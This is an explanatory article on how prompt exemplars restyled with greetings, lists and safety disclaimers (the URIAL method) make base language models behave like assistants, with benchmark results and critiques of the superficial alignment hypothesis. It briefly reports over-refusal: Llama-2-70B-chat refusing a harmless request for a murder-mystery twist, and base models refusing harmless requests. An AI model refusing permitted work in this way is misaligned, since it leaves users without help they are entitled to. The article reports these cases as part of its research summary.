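# Restyling example answers with affirming openers, lists and safety disclaimers

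## How example answers turn a text predictor into an assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. It may not answer a question, because it treats the question as more text to continue. Developers usually fix this by training the model further. A method that takes much less computation leaves the model unchanged and puts a few example questions and answers before the real question, so that the most likely continuation is another answer of the same kind. Each question-and-answer pair is called an exemplar.

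The style of those example answers affects how well they work. Restyling an answer means changing its tone, layout or length but keeping its substance. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, restyled their example answers to open warmly, present the content as a list and close with a reminder or a safety disclaimer. Their method, URIAL, gives a base model three of these examples and a short description of the assistant. With URIAL, some base models scored higher than versions of the same models that had gone through full assistant training.

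### What a base model does with a bare question

In an example from OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, GPT-3, a base model, received a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It output more requests instead, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. GPT-3 was continuing a list, and *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) offers a reason: web pages often list a question among related questions without answering any of them.

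Lin and colleagues report that a base model may also repeat the question, add background to it, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which the base model LLaMA-13B was asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. It produced three numbered items, all variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B after further training on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a base model correctly finished spelling the word "necessary", then switched into Telugu and began counting the written syllables of a place name.

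A base model can have the relevant knowledge and still answer poorly. Zheng and colleagues note that base LLaMA models do well on conventional tests even though people often dislike their answers to open questions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, attribute the mismatch to the training objective, which rewards plausible text rather than correct text. A good textbook will sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that has learned from such books can continue the word "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, and this continuation satisfies the training objective.

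Base models differ a lot in how readily they answer questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six of them 500 math questions without a template and had another model judge whether each output attempted an answer or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models attempted an answer every time, and DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models attempted answers more often when the question was put in a suitable template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer text in the pretraining data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) raises a similar concern about Llama and Mistral, whose training text may include the output of other language models. A recent "base" model may therefore already have learned from assistant-like text, in which case a prompt that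 makes it behave well is weaker evidence of what pure text prediction can do.

### The usual remedy: alignment tuning

Alignment tuning turns a base model into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Chan and colleagues explain that the model still learns to predict the next word, but only the words of the response count toward the training signal, and special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The second stage uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one preferred and one rejected, to push the model toward the preferred kind. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI had people rank outputs, trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Its raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion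 parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The data requirements have grown since. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, then 270,000 preference pairs. But this is still small compared with pretraining. OpenAI said that tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and suggested that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, other methods might bring out those abilities too.

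### Why a prompt can stand in for training

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed that this ability improves greatly as models get larger. In-context alignment applies it to assistant behavior in general, whereas earlier work mostly tried it on narrow tasks such as translation.

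Why should it work? A language model with weights θ defines a probability for every continuation of every text. Write *q* for the user's question and *a* for the output. Then there are three cases:

- With a bare question, the output comes from $p_\theta(a \mid q)$.
- After alignment tuning, it comes from $p_{\theta'}(a \mid q)$, with new weights θ′.
- With exemplars, it comes from $p_\theta(a \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_k, a_k, q)$, with the old weights and a longer context.

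Unlike tuning, example answers in the prompt change the model's input rather than the model itself. After several questions that are each followed by a helpful answer, the most plausible continuation of a new question is another helpful answer. This works only if the base model can already write such an answer.

Often a base model can already reason, and a very small cue can trigger it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens (word fragments) of a base model's output: a period with two line breaks, then "Okay". They gave no examples and no instruction to reason. Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on the math benchmark MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers scored 75%.

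In a late phase of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model, answers that began with "Chicken" went from 2.4% correct to 37.2%, so the word "okay" has no special effect of its own. An opening seems to work because it resembles the opening of a certain kind of document, and the model continues that kind of document. Example answers plausibly work in much the same way, with far more text to show which kind of document to continue, though this experiment did not test them.

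Han tested the effect of adding example answers to the prompt of Llama-2-13B, a base model from Meta. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older, alignment-tuned OpenAI model. With a bare prompt, Llama-2-13B won 11.4% of the comparisons. About eleven randomly drawn examples raised that to 62.9%, and about nine chosen for their similarity to the question raised it to 78.4%. Llama-2-chat, Meta's own tuned version at the same size, won 84.1%. Most of the gain came from having any examples. It may matter that ChatGPT's model wrote all the example answers, so even the random ones showed an assistant's style. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) later varied the format, general instructions and examples in prompts, and found that the examples mattered most.

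Inconsistencies in the exemplars also carry over to the model's answers. When the user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, Han's prompted model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The exemplars retrieved for that request included both refusals and ordinary compliant answers, and Han conjectures that this mixture caused the inconsistency.

### Four prompts and one question

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of prompting a base model. They illustrate the differences with a question about common types of renewable energy.

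The simplest prompt is a template that puts the user's question under a query heading and ends with an answer heading. The layout is the only hint that an answer should come next.

A prompt can also include plain exemplars, which are a few fixed questions with answers placed above the user's question. The renewable-energy question can be one of them, and its plain answer would be little more than "Solar energy, wind energy, …". That answer is correct and teaches the model to answer instead of rambling, but it also teaches the model to be curt. Lin and colleagues observed that people often disliked the resulting answers even when they contained no factual error.

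With retrieved exemplars, the prompt changes for every question. Software searches a large store, here 800,000 instructions with responses, for the instructions most similar to the user's. Somebody who asks about renewable energy would probably get exemplars about power generation or climate, in whatever style their writers used. The search takes time, and because the prompt changes, the computer cannot process it once and reuse the result.

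URIAL again uses a fixed set of exemplars, but with answers rewritten in a new style. The renewable-energy answer now begins "Hello! Absolutely" and lists five numbered sources, from solar to biomass, each with a short heading and an explanation. It ends by saying that every source has advantages and challenges and by inviting further questions. URIAL also adds a preamble before the exemplars that describes the assistant and its rules.

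On Llama-2-7B, the average quality score out of 5 was 2.90 for the template, 3.18 for plain exemplars, 3.72 for retrieved exemplars and 4.33 for URIAL. URIAL scored higher than retrieved exemplars even though its exemplars are usually less close to the user's topic. This comparison does not isolate the effect of style, because URIAL also has the preamble.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

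A few months before URIAL, a group led by researchers at Meta had given a reason to expect results like these. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, the base model can already write in many styles, and tuning selects the assistant's. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

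To test that, Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The examples paired diverse questions with answers in a consistent style. Human raters judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

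If tuning mostly teaches a model a style of answering, then the style of the examples should account for most of tuning's effect. One can test this by rewriting the examples in a different style without adding any facts. It is convenient to test this with examples in a prompt, because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

LIMA gives the hypothesis only partial support, because it shows that a little tuning can produce answers raters like, without showing that more tuning teaches nothing. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) criticizes both LIMA and URIAL on this point, arguing that they show superficial methods achieve alignment to a certain degree but leave open how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics found that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning data.

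Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here *T* is a task, δ is a target score, and *P* is a program that can use a model with weights θ. The formula gives the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. Prompts and training examples both count as part of the program, so the formula measures prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

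Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. With a program of 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph, the base model Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on grade-school math problems. Without help, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. This supports the hypothesis, but prompts, including URIAL's, were very small and brought only modest gains. The higher scores needed longer programs that carried training data or new weights. This suggests that a prompt brings out part of what tuning brings out.

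### Three yardsticks

Most experiments on restyling use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, because open questions have no answer key and human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. However, LLM judges also tend to favor long answers.

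Lin and colleagues built just-eval-instruct to evaluate URIAL. It has 1,000 instructions. For 800 of them, GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects:

- helpfulness, or how well the answer addresses the question
- clarity, which covers structure and coherence
- factuality
- depth, or the level of detail
- engagement, meaning a natural and human-like tone

The other 200 instructions are harmful or adversarial requests, and ChatGPT scores the answers only for safety. The judge must also write a reason for each score, and human checkers approved 94.1% of the GPT-4 reasons they sampled. Separate scores are useful because restyling may affect the aspects differently. For example, a friendly greeting can raise engagement without adding information.

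MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, math, coding and roleplay. Each question has two turns, an opening request and a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge grades the answers from 1 to 10.

*AlpacaEval* reports a win rate, the share of instructions on which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed reference model's. The judge sees the two answers in random order. The reference model was text-davinci-003 in the first version and the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable. The three benchmarks also overlap. Half of the instructions in just-eval-instruct come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so agreement among the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it would be if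 each had its own questions.

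## Which words alignment tuning changes

Lin and colleagues based URIAL's style on a comparison between tuned models and their base models. They looked for words in a tuned model's answers that its base model would have been unlikely to produce. They found few, and most were greetings, list markers, warnings and similar words.

### How the token-shift method works

First, the tuned model answers a question by greedy decoding, which means that it outputs its most probable token at every step. Call the question *q* and the tokens of the answer $o_1, o_2, \dots$ At each position *t*, the base model then receives the question and the tuned model's earlier tokens, $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$, and ranks all possible next tokens by probability. Lin and colleagues call the rank of the tuned model's actual choice its base rank, η, and sort the positions by it:

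- unshifted (η = 1): the base model's first choice is the same token
- marginal (η = 2 or 3): the base model could easily have produced the token by sampling
- shifted (η > 3): the base model was unlikely to produce it

As an invented example, suppose that someone asks for the capital of Australia and the tuned model answers "Great question! The capital is Canberra."

| Tuned model's token | Base model's first choice | Base rank | Type |
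|---|---|---|---|
| Great | What | 40 | shifted |
| question | question | 1 | unshifted |
| ! | ! | 1 | unshifted |
| The | I | 2 | marginal |
| capital | capital | 1 | unshifted |
| is | of | 2 | marginal |
| Canberra | Canberra | 1 | unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | unshifted |

Five of the eight tokens are unshifted, two are marginal and one, a pleasantry, is shifted. "Canberra" is the only word that answers the question, and the base model would have produced it too.

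### Which tokens shift

Lin and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 questions. In the main comparison, between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were within the base model's top three. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were unshifted. The shifted share was 5% to 7% in the breakdown for three pairs of 7B models: Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Similar words shifted in all three pairs, even though Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning and Llama-2-Chat also had reinforcement learning.

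Many of these words correspond to parts of a URIAL answer. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" start an opener. "Here" (as in "Here are some"), "including" and the numeral "1" start a list. "However" often leads into a caveat, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", leads into a closing reminder. "Sorry" and "cannot" also shift often, but it is odd to call them stylistic, because a model that begins its response to a harmful request with "sorry" usually refuses instead of answering.

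The two models' predictions also become more similar as the answer goes on. Their KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, falls, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rises, in places to nearly 1. The average base rank is below 5 soon after the fifth token. Lin and colleagues take all this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

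### Why a few tokens can matter a lot

The 77.7% measures how well a base model continues an assistant's answer that is already under way, not how well it writes one by itself. In the invented example, the base model's top choice for the first token was "What". Continuing from there, it might have asked for the capital of New Zealand and never mentioned Canberra. The method still finds agreement on five of eight tokens because it puts "Great" in place before the base model predicts the second token.

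This is useful for restyling, because the exemplars are meant to get the base model into that kind of text. Lin and colleagues found that the prefix "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to get an untuned model to answer fluently. But it is less useful for judging how much tuning taught the model, because each of the tuned model's earlier choices helps the base model with the next one.

The growing agreement along the answer may also have little to do with tuning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has on average, which they call the branching factor:

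$$B = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

Here *H* is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of an output of *N* tokens given the prompt *x*. A branching factor of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. The branching factor usually fell as the output got longer, in both base and tuned models. An intervention on the earlier text indicated that this decline is largely a general effect of a model conditioning on its own output. Two models that each have only one or two plausible next words will often agree, regardless of how tuning changed them.

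Tuning also narrows the choice of next words, most strongly at the start of an answer, where it can cut the branching factor from about 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues found that a base model's branching factor also drops quickly when it is given a short prefix in a tuned model's style. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the rank test on larger models, including Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B, and found that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. This suggests that a tuned model could steer a base model by choosing the word whenever the base model's top probability is low. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did this for a base model with 70 billion, and most of its interventions came early in the answer. These results fit the idea that tuning mostly selects a kind of text the base model can already write. They are weaker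 evidence that it selects by style alone, because the words a tuned model chooses at uncertain points can also carry content.

In math, changing a few tokens can greatly affect accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With one training recipe, SimpleRL, the base and trained models' predictions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions. The team then had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed strongly. This replaced an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, and raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's own level. Substituting about 29 base-model tokens per solution into the trained model's output lowered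 its accuracy to the base model's level, even though most of those tokens looked reasonable.

Most of these positions would count as unshifted or marginal under Lin and colleagues' categories. Where the base and SimpleRL models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. It is also hard to tell from a word alone whether it is only stylistic. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on math mainly shifted words such as "But" and "So". These are discourse markers, like "However", but in a solution "But" can mark where the model identifies a mistake.

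This result means that one cannot infer a small change in ability from a small share of changed tokens. But it comes from reinforcement learning on math, which is a different kind of training from chat tuning, so it does not show that chat tuning teaches reasoning.

### Recovering tuned behavior from base models

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested the hypothesis another way, by checking whether a base model can produce a tuned model's answers. They used 7B Llama 2 and Mistral models and open-ended questions, such as why parrots can talk or whether the gender wage gap is a myth.

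Lake and colleagues first looked at what tuning removes. When asked the same question repeatedly, tuned models give much more uniform answers than base models. The researchers found that a single long answer from Llama-2-Chat tended to cover the useful points spread across several base-model answers, and that what it left out was mostly unhelpful. On yes-or-no controversies, base models mostly took one side, while the chat model more often presented both. So tuning changes the content of individual answers, even if the base model could already produce all of their points.

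They then tried to make the base model imitate the tuned one. For each question, they drew five answers from the prompted base model and measured their word overlap with the tuned model's answer. Overlap is the number of distinct word stems that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The target was the overlap between two tuned-model answers to the same question, since even these are not identical. Replacing URIAL's human-written example answers with the tuned model's own brought the base model closer to the target, and using examples similar to the question brought it closer still. With the best prompt, the Llama 2 base model reached an overlap of 0.33 on one question set, where the target was 0.34, and 0.31 on the other, where the target was 0.36.

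The match is striking, but the best prompt also included a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to imitate, so the model got help with what to say as well as how to say it. The comparison also favors the base model because it sets the best of five base-model answers against an average for the tuned model. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap is an imperfect measure and that larger models might behave differently. They also left out coding questions. They do show that, for the kind of question they tested, the base model can be prompted to give answers similar to the tuned model's.

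In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask how simple the change from base model to assistant could be. They note that base and tuned models differ on 22.3% of tokens, which is not negligible. Even if the share were negligible, it might be hard to know which tokens to change. Similarly, a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it takes a strong engine to find the other 5%.

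So they wrote an adapter by hand. It multiplies the base model's probability for each next word *w*, given the text so far *x*, by a second probability that comes from fixed rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

*Z(x)* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. There are only three rules:

1. Make the end of the answer steadily more likely as the answer gets longer.
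2. Raise or lower the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts at every position. For example, the rule makes "I" and "We" less likely, because base models often used them to refuse harmless requests.
3. Penalize every token that the answer already contains.

An LLM judge compared the answers with those of a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons on its own and 24.4% with the adapter, where 50% would mean equal quality. Removing the first rule lowered the adapter's win rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%. The rules contain no facts and do not depend on the question, so the ability to answer must come from the base model. But the base model with the adapter is still far from matching the tuned model, and Hewitt and colleagues thought that only one of the three sample answers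 they printed was really good.

Their training experiments suggest why such crude changes help. A Llama-2-7B model trained on LIMA's answers without the questions still won 43.3% of comparisons with the normally tuned model. The base model already gave a question's own answer a higher probability than another question's answer about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the tuned model. It could match answers to questions, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

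The examples did not have to be in an assistant's style. Training only on poems gave a win rate of 22.9%, and the model answered ordinary questions in prose. Training on chess games did not help, and the model answered almost everything with chess games. This complicates the case for URIAL's style, because a base model can start following instructions without seeing any greetings, lists or disclaimers, though they may still improve an answer.

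### How much of tuning is superficial?

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tries to measure directly how much of alignment is superficial. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and a final layer, *W*, converts these into a score for each possible next token, *Wh*. The researchers retrained only *W* in Llama 2 base models to imitate the chat versions. They reasoned that retraining *W* can change which words the model prefers but not how it processes the question.

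The retrained layer recovered all of the chat models' improvement on harmful and toxic requests. On average it recovered 78% of the improvement on a test of truthfulness and 58% on grade-school math. It reproduced the first ten or so tokens of an answer almost perfectly and later tokens less accurately.

One of the math problems asks for the total price of some pastries. The base model just added the three unit prices. With the new final layer, it opened with "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and worked out the cost of each item correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model correctly got 694. Tuning changed only one digit at that point, which counts as a single token but determines whether the answer is right. The change in style also helped with substance, since the new opening led the model to lay out the steps.

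In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of task data. With Llama-3, formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

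They also trained one Llama-3-8B model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 math examples. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math model solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time. For math, at least, a judge's approval of an assistant-like answer is poor evidence that the model can do the task. Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from judged answers to open questions, where such a gap could go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues themselves say that coding, math and interactive agents may still need tuning.

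Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure tuning by the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score. They reply that these findings don't contradict their version of the hypothesis, since a short program may be enough for a good score even if the best possible score takes far more data. They also object to equating "superficial" with the final layer, because retraining that layer needed a longer program than other methods and gave worse results.

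Tuning had a substantial effect in their own measurements. The base model Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on grade-school math. After its developers' full tuning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, although the tuning data had included training problems for that test. On this account, tuning makes abilities that were already in the base model much easier to reach. However, the definition does not mention style. A short program could change how a model works through a problem as well as how it greets the user, so tuning could add little information and still change more than style.

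## The URIAL prompt, line by line

Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's example answers to include words whose probabilities often shift when a model is tuned, such as "Hello", "Here" and "Remember". The default 671-word prompt consists of a preamble and three examples.

### The preamble and the markers

The preamble first describes the text after it as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and explains where the queries and responses appear. Text that opens this way usually continues as a transcript, which is what the base model needs to produce. The preamble then describes the assistant as "helpful, respectful, and honest", and asks for answers that are well structured, detailed and engaging. The answers must not include fake, harmful or illegal content, even if it would be helpful, and the assistant may decline controversial topics.

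Lin and colleagues adapted this text from the system prompt of Llama-2-Chat. They left out its instructions to explain why a question makes no sense and to avoid false information when the answer is unknown. They added the lines about structure, detail and engaging tone, which closely match three of the criteria they gave the GPT-4 judge: clarity, depth and engagement. The preamble therefore describes part of what the judge scores, while the prompts with plain or retrieved exemplars lacked this description.

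The markers show the model where each text begins and ends. Queries and answers have different headings, and each text has three backquotes before and after it. The prompt stops just after the opening backquotes of a new answer. The model continues from there, and the pattern leads it to write closing backquotes when the answer is complete, so software can cut the output at that point. Otherwise the base model might go on to invent the user's next question. Lin and colleagues chose this layout because it worked better than others. Later studies tested the preamble and markers separately.

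### The three example answers

| Question | Opener | Body | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best way to torture a friend who stole money | greeting, sympathy, refusal | advice in ordinary paragraphs | warning against violence, then "I hope it helps!" |
| How a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights | greeting, then a reminder of the law and the suspect's rights | six numbered techniques | warning against intimidation and coercion, then an offer of more help |
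| Common types of renewable energy | greeting, "Absolutely", question restated | five numbered sources | remark on advantages and challenges, then an invitation to ask more |

Lin and colleagues describe their example answers as affirming the user's query, listing items and ending with a summary that includes safety disclaimers. The three answers are less uniform than that. Only the renewable-energy answer explicitly agrees to help, and it is the only one without a safety disclaimer. The torture answer has no list. All three share only a greeting and a friendly last line.

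The torture answer replaces a curt refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot answer this." It begins "Hi! I'm sorry to hear that. However, I cannot assist with that request." The words "sorry", "However" and "cannot" all shift often in tuned models, although "sorry" here expresses sympathy about the theft. The answer then suggests talking to a trusted person and reporting any crime to the authorities. A model could copy the warm tone and still explain how to torture somebody, so this exemplar demonstrates the decision to refuse as well as the style.

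The detective question is legitimate but close to a harmful one. The answer lists practical advice, such as building rapport and using silence, and mentions legal limits before and after the list. This shows the model how to help with a sensitive request instead of refusing it.

Both lists follow the pattern "[n]. [topic]: [details]", which Lin and colleagues chose "to enable efficient information extraction from base LLMs". The pattern may help by dividing a long answer into easy predictions. The likely continuation after a new number is another topic, and after "Geothermal Energy" and a colon it is an explanation of geothermal energy.

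Lin and colleagues took the list format from ChatGPT and similar models. They presume these models often use lists because their reward models were trained on human feedback that favored lists. So although URIAL does not tune the base model, its example answers use a style that other models acquired through tuning.

### From a plain answer to a restyled one

The plain answer to the renewable-energy question, as Lin and colleagues print it, is "Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower, geothermal energy, biomass energy." The restyled answer has the same five sources in the same order. One can get from one to the other in four steps:

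1. **Number the sources and put each on its own line.** The facts stay the same, but the model now has a list to imitate.
2. **Turn each source into a heading and add an explanation.** For example, "geothermal energy" gains three sentences about where the heat comes from, how people use it and how reliable it is. This should lead the model to explain items instead of just naming them.
3. **Add an opener.** "Hello!" sets a conversational tone and "Absolutely" agrees to help. The rest of the sentence restates the question and leads into the list.
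4. **Add a close.** One sentence sums up the five sources and another invites further questions. The topic is harmless, so there is no safety disclaimer.

The answer grows from nine words to about 250, mostly in the second step. That step changes more than style, since it adds explanations of how wind turbines work and where biomass comes from. Adding facts also creates more chances for error. For example, the restyled answer includes the statement that solar panels produce electricity without any damage to the environment, which is wrong once the mining and manufacturing behind them are counted.

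### How base models used the style

Lin and colleagues printed several answers that base models gave with URIAL, mostly to illustrate its strengths. The models did not always copy the whole template. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B correctly answered that it had become Meta. The answer had no greeting or list, but it ended with "Is there anything else you would like to know?", which is the last line of the detective answer.

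In a conversation about a Bloody Mary, Llama-2-7B gave a recipe in numbered steps and replied to the user's thanks in a single line. But it greeted the user again with "Hello!" mid-conversation. It also picked up the habit of adding reminders, even when they had nothing to do with safety. It ended one answer with "Remember, the key is to experiment" and, in another, reminded the user that its proposed names for the drink were only suggestions.

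The list format can also produce padding. When the user asked for a name for the drink, the model offered ten, each with an explanation. The last six just added a word to "The Bloody Mary" (Special, Classic, Deluxe, Supreme, Ultimate and Unstoppable). Llama-2-70B did something similar when asked for a creative twist in a murder mystery. In five of its ten ideas, the killer turned out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 still gave this answer 5 out of 5 on every aspect, including depth. The tuned Llama-2-70B-chat, by contrast, had refused to answer the question.

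### The 2023 results

The main results come from just-eval-instruct. For Llama-2-7B they were:

| Method | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare template | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Plain exemplars | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Retrieved exemplars | 3.98 | 4.52 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 | 157 |
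| URIAL, three exemplars | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
| Tuned model (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 247 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that well-written, stylistic examples work better than retrieved examples on similar topics. The averages support this, but safety accounts for 57% of URIAL's lead and engagement for another 17%. On the other four aspects, the lead was between 0.16 and 0.29 points. URIAL's prompt includes a rule against harmful content and a sample refusal, while the retrieval prompt had no preamble and was not guaranteed to include a refusal. A large part of URIAL's advantage may therefore come from what its prompt demonstrates about harmful requests rather than from how its ordinary answers are written.

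The tuned Llama-2-7B-chat still scored higher than URIAL. With two stronger base models the order reversed:

- Mistral-7B with URIAL scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its tuned version, and was ahead on every aspect. Its answers averaged 186 words, against 155.
- Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.74, against 4.67 for its tuned version. Its answers averaged 171 words, against 258, so greater length cannot explain this lead.

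On the same test, GPT-3.5 scored 4.75 and two versions of GPT-4 scored 4.79 and 4.80. Lin and colleagues infer that tuning may matter less when the base model is strong, at least for the kinds of questions they tested. These models are now several generations old, and later studies retested URIAL on newer ones.

In the comparison with tuned models, all the models picked their most probable token at each step, but only the base models had a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once the model has used them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some tuned models might have done better with other settings.

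Human raters compared pairs of answers to 100 randomly chosen questions as a check on the GPT-based judge. They preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and its tuned version in 8.9%, and called the other 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. The raters agreed with the judge 87.8% of the time overall. These results are good evidence that URIAL's answers were about as good as the tuned models' answers, but weaker evidence that they were better, given the number of ties and the small sample.

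AI2, the research institute behind URIAL, includes another comparison in the method's code repository, using AlpacaEval's questions. With URIAL, Mistral-7B won on helpfulness 31.9% of the time and lost 29.2%, while Llama-2-70B won 35.3% and lost 22.5%. Llama-2-7B won 42.1% and lost 37.0%, although it had scored below its tuned version in the main test.

### More exemplars, fewer exemplars and different ones

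Lin and colleagues also tried prompts with one exemplar and with eight. The one-exemplar prompt keeps only the renewable-energy question. The eight-exemplar prompt keeps the usual three and adds one each on math, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety.

| Exemplars | Prompt size (tokens) | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 543 | not reported | not reported | 4.62 |
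| 3 | 1,011 | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| 8 | 2,026 | 4.37 | 4.62 | not reported |

With one exemplar, Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety, up from 1.50 with the bare template. This is surprising because the one-exemplar prompt has no example of a refusal. The obvious explanation is the preamble's rule against harmful content, though Lin and colleagues give no scores for the preamble alone. The result also means that a strong base model may not need the torture exemplar to learn to refuse. It is unclear whether this holds for smaller models, since the paper gives no one-exemplar results for them.

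Going from three exemplars to eight barely changed the average scores, but for Llama-2-7B, safety rose from 4.29 to 4.97 while every other aspect fell. Depth fell most, from 3.88 to 3.68, and the answers became about 10% shorter. Lin and colleagues recommend three exemplars as a compromise between performance and cost.

Lin and colleagues also replaced all three exemplars with different ones and tested the new prompt on Mistral-7B. The average score went from 4.63 to 4.64, no aspect moved by more than 0.03, and the average answer length stayed at 186 words. They take this to mean that URIAL does not depend on particular exemplars. The result suggests that the topics matter little, which fits the idea that the model mainly picks up a manner of answering. But they tried only one alternative set on one model, and if the new answers were in the same style, the test cannot show how much that style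 contributed.

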